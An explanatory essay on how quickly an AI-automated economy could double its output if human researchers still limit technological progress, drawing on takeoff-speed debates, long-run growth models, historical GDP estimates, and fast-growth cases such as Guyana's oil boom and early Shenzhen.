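# How fast the economy could double if AI does the work but human researchers still limit new technology

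## What do slow takeoff, doubling time and human-limited research mean?

AI could come to do most of the jobs in an economy, in factories as well as offices, while people still make the scientific and engineering breakthroughs. How fast could such an economy grow? World output grew 3.5 percent in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 percent for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, while some people closer to AI development expect output to double every year or so. Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about which work machines can take over and where new technology comes from, so the estimates are hard to interpret without clear definitions.

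### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Setting that expression equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 50 percent growth, g is 0.5 and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.405, or about 1.7 years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) | Equivalent continuous rate |
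|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 | 0.030 per year |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 0.095 per year |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 | 0.26 per year |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 58 | 0.41 per year |
| 100% | 1.0 year | 1,024 | 0.69 per year |

Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years only when growth is slow. For 100 percent growth it gives 0.7 years, but an economy growing at that rate doubles in one year.

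The last column matters because technical papers usually report continuous rates, which treat growth as compounding at every instant. A continuous rate r multiplies output by e^r over a year, so annual growth is e^r − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. The difference between the continuous rate and annual growth is negligible at 3 percent but large at high rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a calculation of how fast a fully automated economy could expand with present production methods, gives a continuous rate of 0.61 per year for one of its cases. That corresponds to annual growth of 84 percent, not 61 percent, and a doubling time of 1.1 years. The same calculation gives 0.85 per year when plants run around the clock, which means 134 percent annual growth and a doubling every ten months.

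### What "slow" takeoff means

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling.

A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19 percent a year. If the world economy grew by 5, 12, 22 and 40 percent in successive years and then by 100 percent in the fifth, this would be a slow takeoff, because output would double over the first four years. Growth of 3, 3, 3 and 30 percent followed by 100 percent would be a fast takeoff, because output would rise by only 42 percent over the first four years. Christiano describes a more extreme fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without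 passing through 30 percent.

"Slow" therefore describes faster growth than the world has ever had. World output has never doubled in four years, and at the current pace doubling takes more than two decades. The word has caused much confusion, partly because Nick Bostrom had used it differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and points out that a smooth takeoff could well finish earlier because AI systems would be contributing to further AI development throughout.

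Kokotajlo checked the four-to-one ratio against estimates of gross world product since prehistory, looking for periods when output doubled in n years without an earlier doubling in 4n years or less. He found two apparent cases, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The data for those millennia are sparse. On these figures, a fast takeoff would have almost no precedent, but growth has accelerated so few times that two possible exceptions are significant.

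Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. The earlier systems would be good enough to produce, say, 50 percent growth but not 100 percent, and he thought the gap between the two stages would probably last years rather than months or decades. His argument assumes that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone builds it first. It also assumes that a somewhat worse version of transformative AI would still have a very large economic effect, because developers try to make their systems useful from the start.

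Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very abruptly, rejects the second premise. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which contains his line-by-line response to the essay and a debate, he grants that precursors always exist but denies that their effects must be proportionate. For example, a nuclear pile just short of criticality contains nearly all the technology of a working one but produces little power. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep the intermediate systems out of much of the economy, so that output stays on trend until the end. Whether a four-year doubling would come first depends partly on how quickly factories could be built and converted, and neither man settles that question. Annual growth of 50 to 100 percent belongs to Christiano's intermediate stage, which would last long enough to notice only if something held back the next stage.

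Human-limited research might make takeoff slow, but it is an extra assumption that Christiano did not make. In the 2021 debate, he described AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. Takeoff can be slow in his sense even if machines take over research completely, as long as they do so gradually.

### More machines, more workers, better methods

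Economists trace growth in output to three sources: more capital, such as machines, vehicles and buildings; more labour; and better technology, which lets the same capital and labour produce more. Improvements in technology are usually measured by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of capital and labour combined.

In today's economy, adding capital alone cannot sustain growth. If capital earns about a third of national income, as textbooks commonly assume, doubling every machine and building while the workforce stays the same raises output by about 26 percent. Doubling them again adds another 26 percent but costs twice as much, and each doubling leaves more equipment to maintain. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that extra factories are of little use now because nobody would be available to staff them. Accordingly, people in the United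 States consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

Robots and AI systems would change this arithmetic because they are capital that does the work of labour. Doubling the machines would then also double the workforce, and so double output. How far this holds depends on how completely machines can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms choose when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use roughly 20 percent more machines per worker when the elasticity is 2, but only about 5 percent more when it is 0.5.

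The elasticity of substitution between machines and workers matters little when their quantities change slightly, but it matters a great deal when the changes are large. Suppose a standard production function with a constant elasticity gives machines and workers equal weight at the start, and the number of machines then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays fixed. Output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output does not quite double, and no number of additional machines could take it past double, because the fixed workforce limits output.

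Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, base their account of growth on this low-elasticity case, which they call "weak links". In their model, production consists of many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Even after rapidly improving capital has taken over most of these tasks, output depends on those still left to slowly improving labour. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of a car, some parts of which could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but which goes only as fast as the other parts allow. The post adds that software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so making all software free would bring a limited gain. Both examples concern partial automation, so they do not show that a bottleneck would remain if machines could perform every task in production. The post acknowledges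 that the gains could be very large in that case.

Technology differs from capital and labour because any number of producers can use it at once. A furnace can be in only one steelworks at a time, but every steelworks can use the same method for running furnaces on 10 percent less fuel. Economists call technology non-rival for this reason. To double its output with existing methods, an economy needs twice as many furnaces and workers (human or robotic), but it does not need to discover the methods again. If it doubles both and also finds better methods, output more than doubles.

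A small group of human researchers can serve an economy of any size, because an improvement that raises output by 2 percent does so whether the economy has a hundred factories or a million. A shortage of researchers therefore limits how quickly each machine improves, but it need not stop the number of machines from growing.

### Frozen, human-limited and AI-driven technology

Forecasts of growth after automation use one of three assumptions about technological progress, and readers often mistake a result based on one assumption for a result based on another.

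Under frozen technology, machines replace workers and nothing else improves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes this assumption, except for the advances needed to automate labour, and finds that the economy could double in about a year if it reinvested all its output. Economists may find growth without new ideas odd, because the usual theory assumes that workers can't be manufactured, but Binder argues that an economy that builds its own workers can grow by building more of them. The result is about what is physically possible with known methods. It does not yet cover how much people would choose to consume instead of reinvesting, or what the statistics would record. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, treats measured GDP as a poor guide to technological change in any case.

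With human-limited research, technology improves no faster than human researchers can improve it, possibly with AI as an assistant. The standard framework is semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this theory to AI research and states that a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential progress. Each further percentage gain takes them longer than the last. Automating part of their work helps for a while, but if the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually determine the overall pace.

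That result is about technology, not output. Suppose $100 of fully automated machinery produces $60 of new machinery a year, of which $10 replaces what has worn out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by 50 percent a year indefinitely, without any research. If human researchers also raise the machines' productivity by 2 percent a year, the growth rate rises to about 51 percent after one year and about 63 percent after ten. Each year's research adds only a little to growth, but the gains build up as the machinery copies itself faster. The example leaves out resource depletion, construction delays and any task that still needs a person, all of which would lower these growth rates.

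When AI does the research, better technology increases the supply of researchers, so progress can speed up further progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models this for AI software. It assumes that the research is fully automated and that better software raises the effective number of researchers in proportion, though the paper concedes that the second assumption may be questionable. On its estimates, each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take roughly 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. The calculation covers only software quality and does not imply that steel or electricity output would double on the same schedule.

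Research may not stay human-limited for long. Binder expects the assumption of frozen technology to fail within a few doublings of output, once AI minds vastly outnumber human ones and begin to develop their own technology. In the 2021 debate, Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not do so for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

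## Why did world growth speed up for millennia and then stop speeding up?

When people began to farm, world output took thousands of years to double. Its most recent doubling took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Growth sped up over most of that history but stopped speeding up around 1970. Some people who expect AI to make output double every year or two cite the long acceleration, because it makes today's growth rate look like part of a continuing rise. The usual explanation for why the acceleration stopped matters a great deal for an economy in which AI does the work and people do the research.

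### Ten thousand years of output

Nobody measured GDP before modern times, so economists have to reconstruct it. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. For income after 1820, he used figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For earlier periods, he inferred income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, an extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars, and De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times.

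De Long also made an allowance for new goods. Ordinary GDP statistics don't reflect that nobody in 1800 could buy antibiotics at any price. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then, and multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. The doubling times below come from his totals with and without this allowance.

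| Period | Average doubling time | With the allowance for new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 11,000 years | same |
| 5000–1000 BC | 1,100 years | same |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 650 years | same |
| AD 1–1000 | 1,070 years | same |
| 1000–1500 | 680 years | same |
| 1500–1800 | 190 years | same |
| 1800–1900 | 60 years | 38 years |
| 1900–1950 | 36 years | 26 years |
| 1950–1970 | 15 years | 13 years |
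| 1970–2000 | 21 years | 17 years |

The speed-up was uneven, and growth in the first millennium AD was slower than in the millennium before. Most of the acceleration that anyone can date with confidence came after 1500. Since 1970, the world economy has taken longer to double.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that the world economy usually grows at a constant rate and very occasionally switches to a much faster one. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised until 2000, fitted this idea to De Long's series, including the allowance for new goods. He replaced the population figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which came from a single source forty years old, with newer estimates that draw on genetic evidence and reach back to 2 million BC. His preferred model has three modes:

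| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

The comparison for hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled roughly every 34 million years. The model also estimates how abruptly each mode replaced the last. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. Industry replaced farming gradually, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farms with better equipment.

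In Hanson's model, the economy was still approaching industry's doubling time of 6.3 years. His formula puts growth halfway between the farming and industry rates when industry overtakes farming, which works out at about 5.7 percent a year in 2020. Actual growth in 2025 was about 2 percentage points lower, and the allowance for new goods would close only about 0.7 points of that gap. A simpler version of the model, which adds up four exponential curves, puts the industrial doubling time at 15 years from 1903 onwards. But it needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time from 1730, which Hanson found hard to interpret.

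If the next jump is as large as one of the earlier jumps, the preferred model gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-curve version gives a range from under three weeks to four years. In the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000) expects a doubling time in days and calls the evidence for it weak. Three or four past jumps are a very small sample, and the estimate changes by a factor of a hundred depending on the formula that joins the curves. The method also doesn't explain what would cause the next jump, so we can't use it to judge whether an economy could make that jump while human researchers still limit new technology.

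### People, ideas and more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered a mechanism. His simplest model has three parts.

Output depends on technology A and population p, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × p^α

Because α is below 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person, A × p^(α−1), therefore falls as population rises.

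Population then grows until income per person is back at a constant level ȳ, at which births just balance deaths. This is the assumption Thomas Malthus made famous. Solving for population gives:

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.

Finally, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use every invention. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

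growth rate of A = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Putting the three parts together, population grows at the rate g × p / (1 − α). The growth rate is proportional to the number of people already alive.

In this model, each doubling of population also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If population starts out growing at 0.05 percent a year, the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 500, the third 250, and so on. The total approaches 2,000 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population. Three engineers fitted a curve of this kind to population data in 1960, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumed that they were joking.

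The formula nevertheless describes most of the population record well. In Kremer's regression, annual population growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people. That gives 1.6 percent for 1960, when three billion people were alive and the actual rate was about 2 percent. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact and so could not share inventions. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth, as the mechanism implies.

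Kremer's calculations count against the idea that technology sped up by feeding on itself, regardless of population. The feedback would have to be so strong that the postwar doubling of technology would have raised its growth rate eightfold, and nothing like that happened. Even if each invention adds only a fixed amount to technology, and so a shrinking percentage, population growth in Kremer's own loop between population and technology still rises roughly with the two-thirds power of population. For most of history, growing numbers of people could therefore more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

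### Roodman's projection for 2047

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to output and treated history as partly random, so that an epidemic or a change in climate could delay an invention by centuries. Leaving out the random shocks and depreciation, his equation is:

growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

B measures how strongly the economy's growth rate rises with its size. Growth is exponential if B is zero and accelerates if B is above zero. Using figures back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a similar range using De Long's data, with growth rates rising by roughly 40 to 70 percent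 when the economy doubles.

Projected forward from 2019, Roodman's model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047. The probability that it never does is about 10^−69. Roodman does not offer this as a forecast, since infinite output is physically impossible. He suggests that output might still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy might collapse if growth destroys a natural resource it depends on. He concludes that the world economy is less stable over the long run than it has looked over the past two centuries.

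The date is less informative than it seems. If B is 0.55 and we again leave out the random shocks, an explosion 28 years away requires the economy to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year already, roughly twice the actual rate. In another version of the abstract, Roodman acknowledges that the model fits poorly with the stable growth of recent decades. The tiny probability of avoiding an explosion holds only if the equation still applies, and the slowdown since 1970 is a reason to doubt that it does.

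### How much of the early record is guesswork?

The ancient data are so poor that the whole pattern is in doubt. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no support for the claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth acceleration over ten thousand years. When he fitted an equation like Kremer's to the population series up to 1700, he could not rule out plain exponential growth. He also thinks the model exaggerates the role of invention before modern times, when much growth came from clearing land and from the spread of crops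 and draft animals.

The studies are not independent. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, and Hanson took his output figures from De Long. De Long estimated early incomes from population growth by assuming a Malthusian relationship between the two, so his estimates cannot serve as a separate test of Kremer's Malthusian model. He also warned that agreement among long-run population estimates did not make them correct.

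Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff depends on how suddenly growth can change, replied under Garfinkel's post and agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy. A calculation from his side of the exchange shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on those figures. On the standard estimates, output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. Ten thousand years at that pace would have multiplied output by 13,000, but De Long's estimates show only a 50-fold increase between 10,000 BC and AD 1, which looks like overwhelming evidence of acceleration. If the figure for AD 1 is too low and output only doubled by 1500, the same method gives a 100-fold increase for the earlier period, which is close to De Long's estimate.

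Christiano still considered continuous acceleration the better guess. It needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate modes, and it fits the data since 1500, the only reasonably good data, much better than three exponential curves do. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not follow any particular curve. I doubt the existing figures could settle this.

Kokotajlo's search for sudden doublings, AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), has the same weakness. It found two apparent cases before 3000 BC, using figures from Wikipedia, which took most of them from De Long. In De Long's series, output rose from 0.43 to 0.77 billion dollars between 8000 and 4000 BC, just short of doubling, and then doubled to 1.59 billion by 3000 BC. If the figure for 4000 BC were 12 percent higher, this precedent would disappear,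 and one estimate that De Long cites puts the population around 5000 BC at eight times the usual figure.

The case between 10,000 and 4000 BC is harder to dismiss, because at the earlier pace output would have taken roughly 45,000 years to double. AI Impacts also looked at the three centuries after 1300, when output doubled although it had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. That period does not qualify, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Part of the rise after 1300 was also a recovery, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because growth passed through intermediate rates on the way up, as it would in Christiano's slow takeoff.

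Garfinkel concluded that history gives less reason to expect another growth explosion than many people suppose. But another explosion is still possible even if past growth sped up in separate jumps. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that if industry was a new mode of growth, a still faster mode might follow it.

### Why more output stopped producing more people

The end of the acceleration is much better documented than its beginning. In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts to technology at once, so income per person never rises. His fuller model limits how fast population can grow. If α is two-thirds and technology improves by 1 percent a year, population must grow by about 3 percent a year to keep income per person constant. As technology improves faster, population eventually can't grow fast enough, and income per person rises.

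As people become richer, they raise more surviving children at low incomes but fewer at higher incomes. Time spent on children then costs more in lost wages, especially as women's earnings rise, and parents put more into each child's education. Population growth therefore falls while output is still rising, a change called the demographic transition. In Kremer's model, the feedback loop between population and ideas causes this transition by making people rich.

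World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. The average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the UN figures that Roodman cites. At eight billion people, Kremer's simple regression would give population growth of about 4 percent a year, but the actual rate is about 1 percent. Scott Alexander popularised the explanation that falling birth rates ended the acceleration in Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), which plots doubling times falling towards zero in the early twenty-first century until the demographic transition interrupts the trend.

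The explanation accounts well for why growth did not keep accelerating, but not for the whole slowdown. In De Long's figures without the allowance for new goods, output growth fell by about 1.4 percentage points between 1950–1970 and 1970–2000. Slower population growth directly contributed less than 0.2 points, and the rest came from slower growth in income per person. Fewer new researchers may have contributed to that, but such an effect would take time to appear. The United States is puzzling for a different reason, because its income per person grew steadily, averaging 1.7 percent a year, while its population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s.

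Roodman's theoretical model gives a more general explanation of why steady growth is possible now. If output feeds back into every input, including people and technology, growth in the model almost never settles at a constant positive rate, and instead either dies away or explodes. It can settle once some input grows at a rate that output does not influence. People have come close to being such an input, because extra output no longer produces extra people. Steady growth may not last, though. In a plain-language post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment.

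### Would AI restart the loop?

Machines could take the place of the missing people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), develops this argument. Output pays for more machine workers, as it once supported more people, and if those machines also do research, growth accelerates as it does in Kremer's model.

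If human researchers still limit new technology, a larger economy can move more people into research only until it runs out of suitable people. After that, more output still builds more machines but no longer keeps speeding up the production of ideas, so the feedback loop that drove the historical acceleration stays broken. The speed of growth would depend mainly on how long a set of machines takes to reproduce itself, which can't be inferred from Roodman's curve.

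The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that Davidson's result depends on the exact value of one parameter. Once machines replace labour entirely, output depends on accumulated capital raised to some power. Growth accelerates towards infinity if that power is above 1, but diminishing returns eventually slow it if the power is even slightly below 1. The objection is correct about the distant future, but a power of exactly 1 is not an arbitrary choice when technology stands still, because doubling every input then doubles output. Scarce land and poorer ores would lower the power, and the further it fell below 1, the faster growth would slow. At a power of 0.95, a stock of machines that initially grew 50 percent a year would still grow about 33 percent a year after expanding a thousandfold, ignoring wear.

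## Has any economy grown by 50 to 100 percent in a year?

Several economies have grown by more than 50 percent in a year, and three of them appear to have doubled their output. All were small, and each was either recovering from a collapse or starting to sell newly found oil.

| Economy and year | Real GDP growth | Population, roughly | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea, 1997 | 150% (95% in another series) | 0.5 million | New oilfield, very small base |
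| Libya, 2012 | 104% to 123% | 6 million | Oil exports restarted after civil war |
| Liberia, 1997 | 106% | 2.5 million | End of civil war |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1996 | 89% | 4 million | End of war, foreign aid |
| Macau, 2023 | 75% | 0.7 million | Casinos reopened to visitors after the pandemic |
| Equatorial Guinea, 1996 | 67% | 0.5 million | New oilfield, very small base |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2001 | 63% | 0.6 million | More oil |
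| Guyana, 2022 | 63% | 0.8 million | New oilfield |
| Iraq, 2004 | 52% | 27 million | Recovery after the 2003 invasion |

The figures for Macau and Guyana come from the International Monetary Fund. Those for Equatorial Guinea and Liberia come from Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* and *Liberia GDP Growth Rate 1961-2025*, and Bosnia's comes from a copy of the World Bank series that the GitHub user bumbeishvili posted. Iraq's is an early estimate from The World Factbook's *Rank Order*. Each of these economies produced less than half of one percent of world output.

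Some of the figures are very uncertain. Trading Economics, using data from the Bank of Central African States, puts Equatorial Guinea's growth in 1997 at 95.3 percent, while the Macrotrends table puts it at 150.0 percent. One likely reason is that real growth depends heavily on the price at which statisticians value oil relative to other goods. For example, imagine a country that produces $100 million of other goods every year while its oil output rises from 1 million to 6 million barrels. If statisticians value the oil at $20 a barrel, GDP rises from $120 million to $220 million, or by 83 percent. At $40 a barrel, the same increase in oil output raises GDP by 143 percent.

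Revisions can also erase a record high. Global Finance's *Countries with Lowest GDP Growth 2022* gave Libya growth of 177.3 percent for 2021, which would have been the highest figure in the table. The IMF (2025) now puts it at 28.3 percent.

### Rebounds from war and closure

Libya's economy more than doubled in 2012, by World Bank and IMF estimates, after shrinking by 62 percent in 2011 during the war that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. The World Bank first put the 2012 growth at 104 percent, according to Libya Herald (2014), and MEES reports an IMF figure of 105 percent. A later edition of the World Bank series, which CEIC's *Libya Gross Domestic Product* reproduces, gives 123 percent. Even on that figure, output in 2012 was about 15 percent below its 2010 level, because recovering from a 62 percent loss takes growth of 163 percent.

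Libya's growth came from oil. MEED's *New law threatens Libya's economy* (2013) reports that production rose from an average of 480,000 barrels a day in 2011 to 1.45 million in 2012. Libya had only to repair and reopen its existing wells, pipelines and ports.

Liberia's collapse was longer and deeper. Its output fell every year from 1990 to 1995, to about a seventh of its 1989 level. It then grew by 12 percent in 1996 and 106 percent in 1997, but was still less than a third of its 1989 level. Macau's output fell by more than half in 2020, when visitors stopped coming, and was still about a fifth below its 2019 level after growing by 75 percent in 2023.

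Bosnia is a slightly better guide to how fast an economy can build, because the war had destroyed much of its capital. Its economy grew by 21 percent in 1995, 89 percent in 1996 and 34 percent in 1997. But foreign donors paid for much of the rebuilding. Werker (2012), a study of countries that sustained double-digit growth, attributes Bosnia's growth from 1994 to 2004 to post-war recovery and international assistance. People in all these places already knew how to do the work, so the rebounds put very little strain on the supply of skills.

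### How Guyana grew fivefold in five years

Unlike a rebound, new oil can raise output far above its previous peak. Guyana's economy grew by 43 percent in 2020, 20 percent in 2021, 63 percent in 2022, 34 percent in 2023 and 44 percent in 2024. By 2024 its output was 5.4 times its 2019 level. That is an average growth rate of 40 percent a year, which doubles output in just over two years.

A group of companies led by ExxonMobil found the oil off Guyana's coast in 2015 and began pumping it at the end of 2019. They brought in almost everything they needed from abroad. Asian shipyards built or converted the floating production vessels, each an oil platform, processing plant and storage tank in one, and foreign specialists drilled the wells with methods they had developed elsewhere. ExxonMobil put the cost of the second vessel and its wells at about $6 billion. That was more than Guyana's GDP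 in 2019, so the country could not have paid for the project out of that year's output even if it had saved all of it.

Growth therefore came in steps. Output jumped in 2022, after the second vessel started production early that year, and again in 2024, after the third started in late 2023. According to Our World in Data's *Guyana’s oil-driven economy has seen the world’s fastest growth*, oil production rose by 860 percent between 2020 and 2025. The rest of the economy also grew by about 12 percent in 2022, which is very fast by ordinary standards but less than a fifth of the headline rate.

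Residents' income rose much less than GDP, because GDP counts everything produced in a country, whoever owns it. Guyana's contract lets the oil companies keep up to three-quarters of the oil revenue to recover their costs. They split the rest equally with the government, which also collects a 2 percent royalty. When the companies recover the maximum, the government receives about $14.50 from every $100 of oil. Our World in Data puts Guyana's GDP per person at more than three times the world average, but notes that the country has published no official poverty estimates since production began. Ireland's GDP grew by 25 percent in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved intellectual property there, which added even less to residents' income.

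Equatorial Guinea shows how long such growth can last. The country was poor before its oil boom, with GDP per person of about $390 to $460 during the 1980s in 2010 dollars, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*. World Bank growth rates imply that output rose about fortyfold between 1995 and 2008, doubling every two and a half years on average. Then the oil fields aged and the oil price fell, and by 2023 output was 37 percent lower than in 2012.

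Oil booms in somewhat larger countries have brought lower peak growth. Libya's best year of the 1960s was 1964, when its economy grew by 45 percent, according to StatisticsTimes' *GDP Growth of Libya* (2024). Its output more than tripled between 1961 and 1965. In Azerbaijan, which had over eight million people, growth peaked at 34.5 percent in 2006, and output doubled in three years.

An oil boom is a poor model for an automated economy in one important respect, because robots and factories would have to produce the next round of equipment themselves. Guyana can add production vessels only because shipyards elsewhere build them and investors elsewhere pay for them, and its growth will end when the companies have developed the field.

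### Shenzhen, where workers were plentiful

The GDP of Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong, grew by an average of about 58 percent a year from 1980 to 1984, according to Chinese official figures. At that rate, output doubles about every eighteen months. Shenzhen had little oil and no war to recover from. In 1980 China made it a special economic zone, where foreign firms could set up factories under looser rules and lower taxes than in the rest of the country.

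Like Guyana, Shenzhen imported its capital and technology, mostly from or through Hong Kong. It also drew workers from the countryside, which more than doubled its population between 1980 and 1984, and millions more came over the next two decades. Firms could build another factory on a known design and staff it almost at once, so labour shortages did not limit growth as they would in most places. Growth did not require new inventions because the factories used equipment and methods that Hong Kong firms had used for years.

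Shenzhen's early growth is the closest any place has come to the conditions that AI might create, with abundant labour and slowly changing technology. It suggests that growth of more than 50 percent a year is possible for several years. However, the city started from almost nothing, with a GDP of less than 200 million yuan in 1979, and construction made up much of its early growth. Growth fell to about 25 percent in 1985 and below 3 percent in 1986, when the central government tightened credit. It then recovered, and over the four decades after 1979 it averaged more than 20 percent a year, which doubled the economy about every three and a half years.

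China's other early zones grew much more slowly than Shenzhen. From 1980 to 1984, Zhuhai grew about 32 percent a year, Xiamen about 13 percent and Shantou about 9 percent. They could all recruit migrants under similar rules, so cheap labour alone cannot explain Shenzhen's rate. Shenzhen's firms also had Hong Kong's investors, managers and port nearby.

### How much did capital and workers add in East Asia?

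Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew more slowly than Shenzhen but did so for decades, and economists have studied their growth in much more detail. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), the economist Alwyn Young tried to measure how much of it came from adding capital and labour and how much from getting more out of them. He used the standard method of growth accounting, which credits total factor productivity (TFP) with whatever growth the added capital and labour cannot explain:

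TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

In Singapore, output grew by 8.7 percent a year. Capital grew by about 11.5 percent a year and received about half of national income, so it contributed 5.6 percentage points of that growth. Labour, adjusted for education and experience, grew by 5.7 percent and contributed 2.9 points, which left only 0.2 points for total factor productivity (TFP).

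| Economy, 1966–1990 | Output growth per year | From capital | From labour | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong (to 1991) | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.7% | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| South Korea (excluding farming) | 10.3% | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan (excluding farming) | 9.4% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Paul Krugman had already made Young's early results famous in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), which compared Singapore's growth to the Soviet Union's. Singapore had raised the employed share of its population from 27 to 51 percent and investment from 11 to more than 40 percent of output. Krugman pointed out that Singapore could not double either figure again.

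Chang-Tai Hsieh challenged the result for Singapore in 2002. If capital had built up so quickly without better technology, returns on investment should have fallen sharply, because each new machine would have earned less than the last. Hsieh found that returns had stayed roughly constant. He recalculated TFP from wages and returns to capital instead of from quantities, since wages and returns can rise together only if an economy is producing more from the same inputs. His estimates of annual TFP growth matched Young's closely for South Korea and Hong Kong, but were about one percentage point higher for Taiwan and more than two points higher for Singapore. Young had already criticised the data in an earlier version of Hsieh's paper. They disagreed partly about whether Singapore's national accounts overstated investment.

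Richard Nelson and Howard Pack raised a different objection in 1999. They argued that firms could keep investing profitably only because their managers and engineers were learning to use unfamiliar technology. Growth accounting attributes the whole return on that investment to the machines, even though much of that return depended on the learning.

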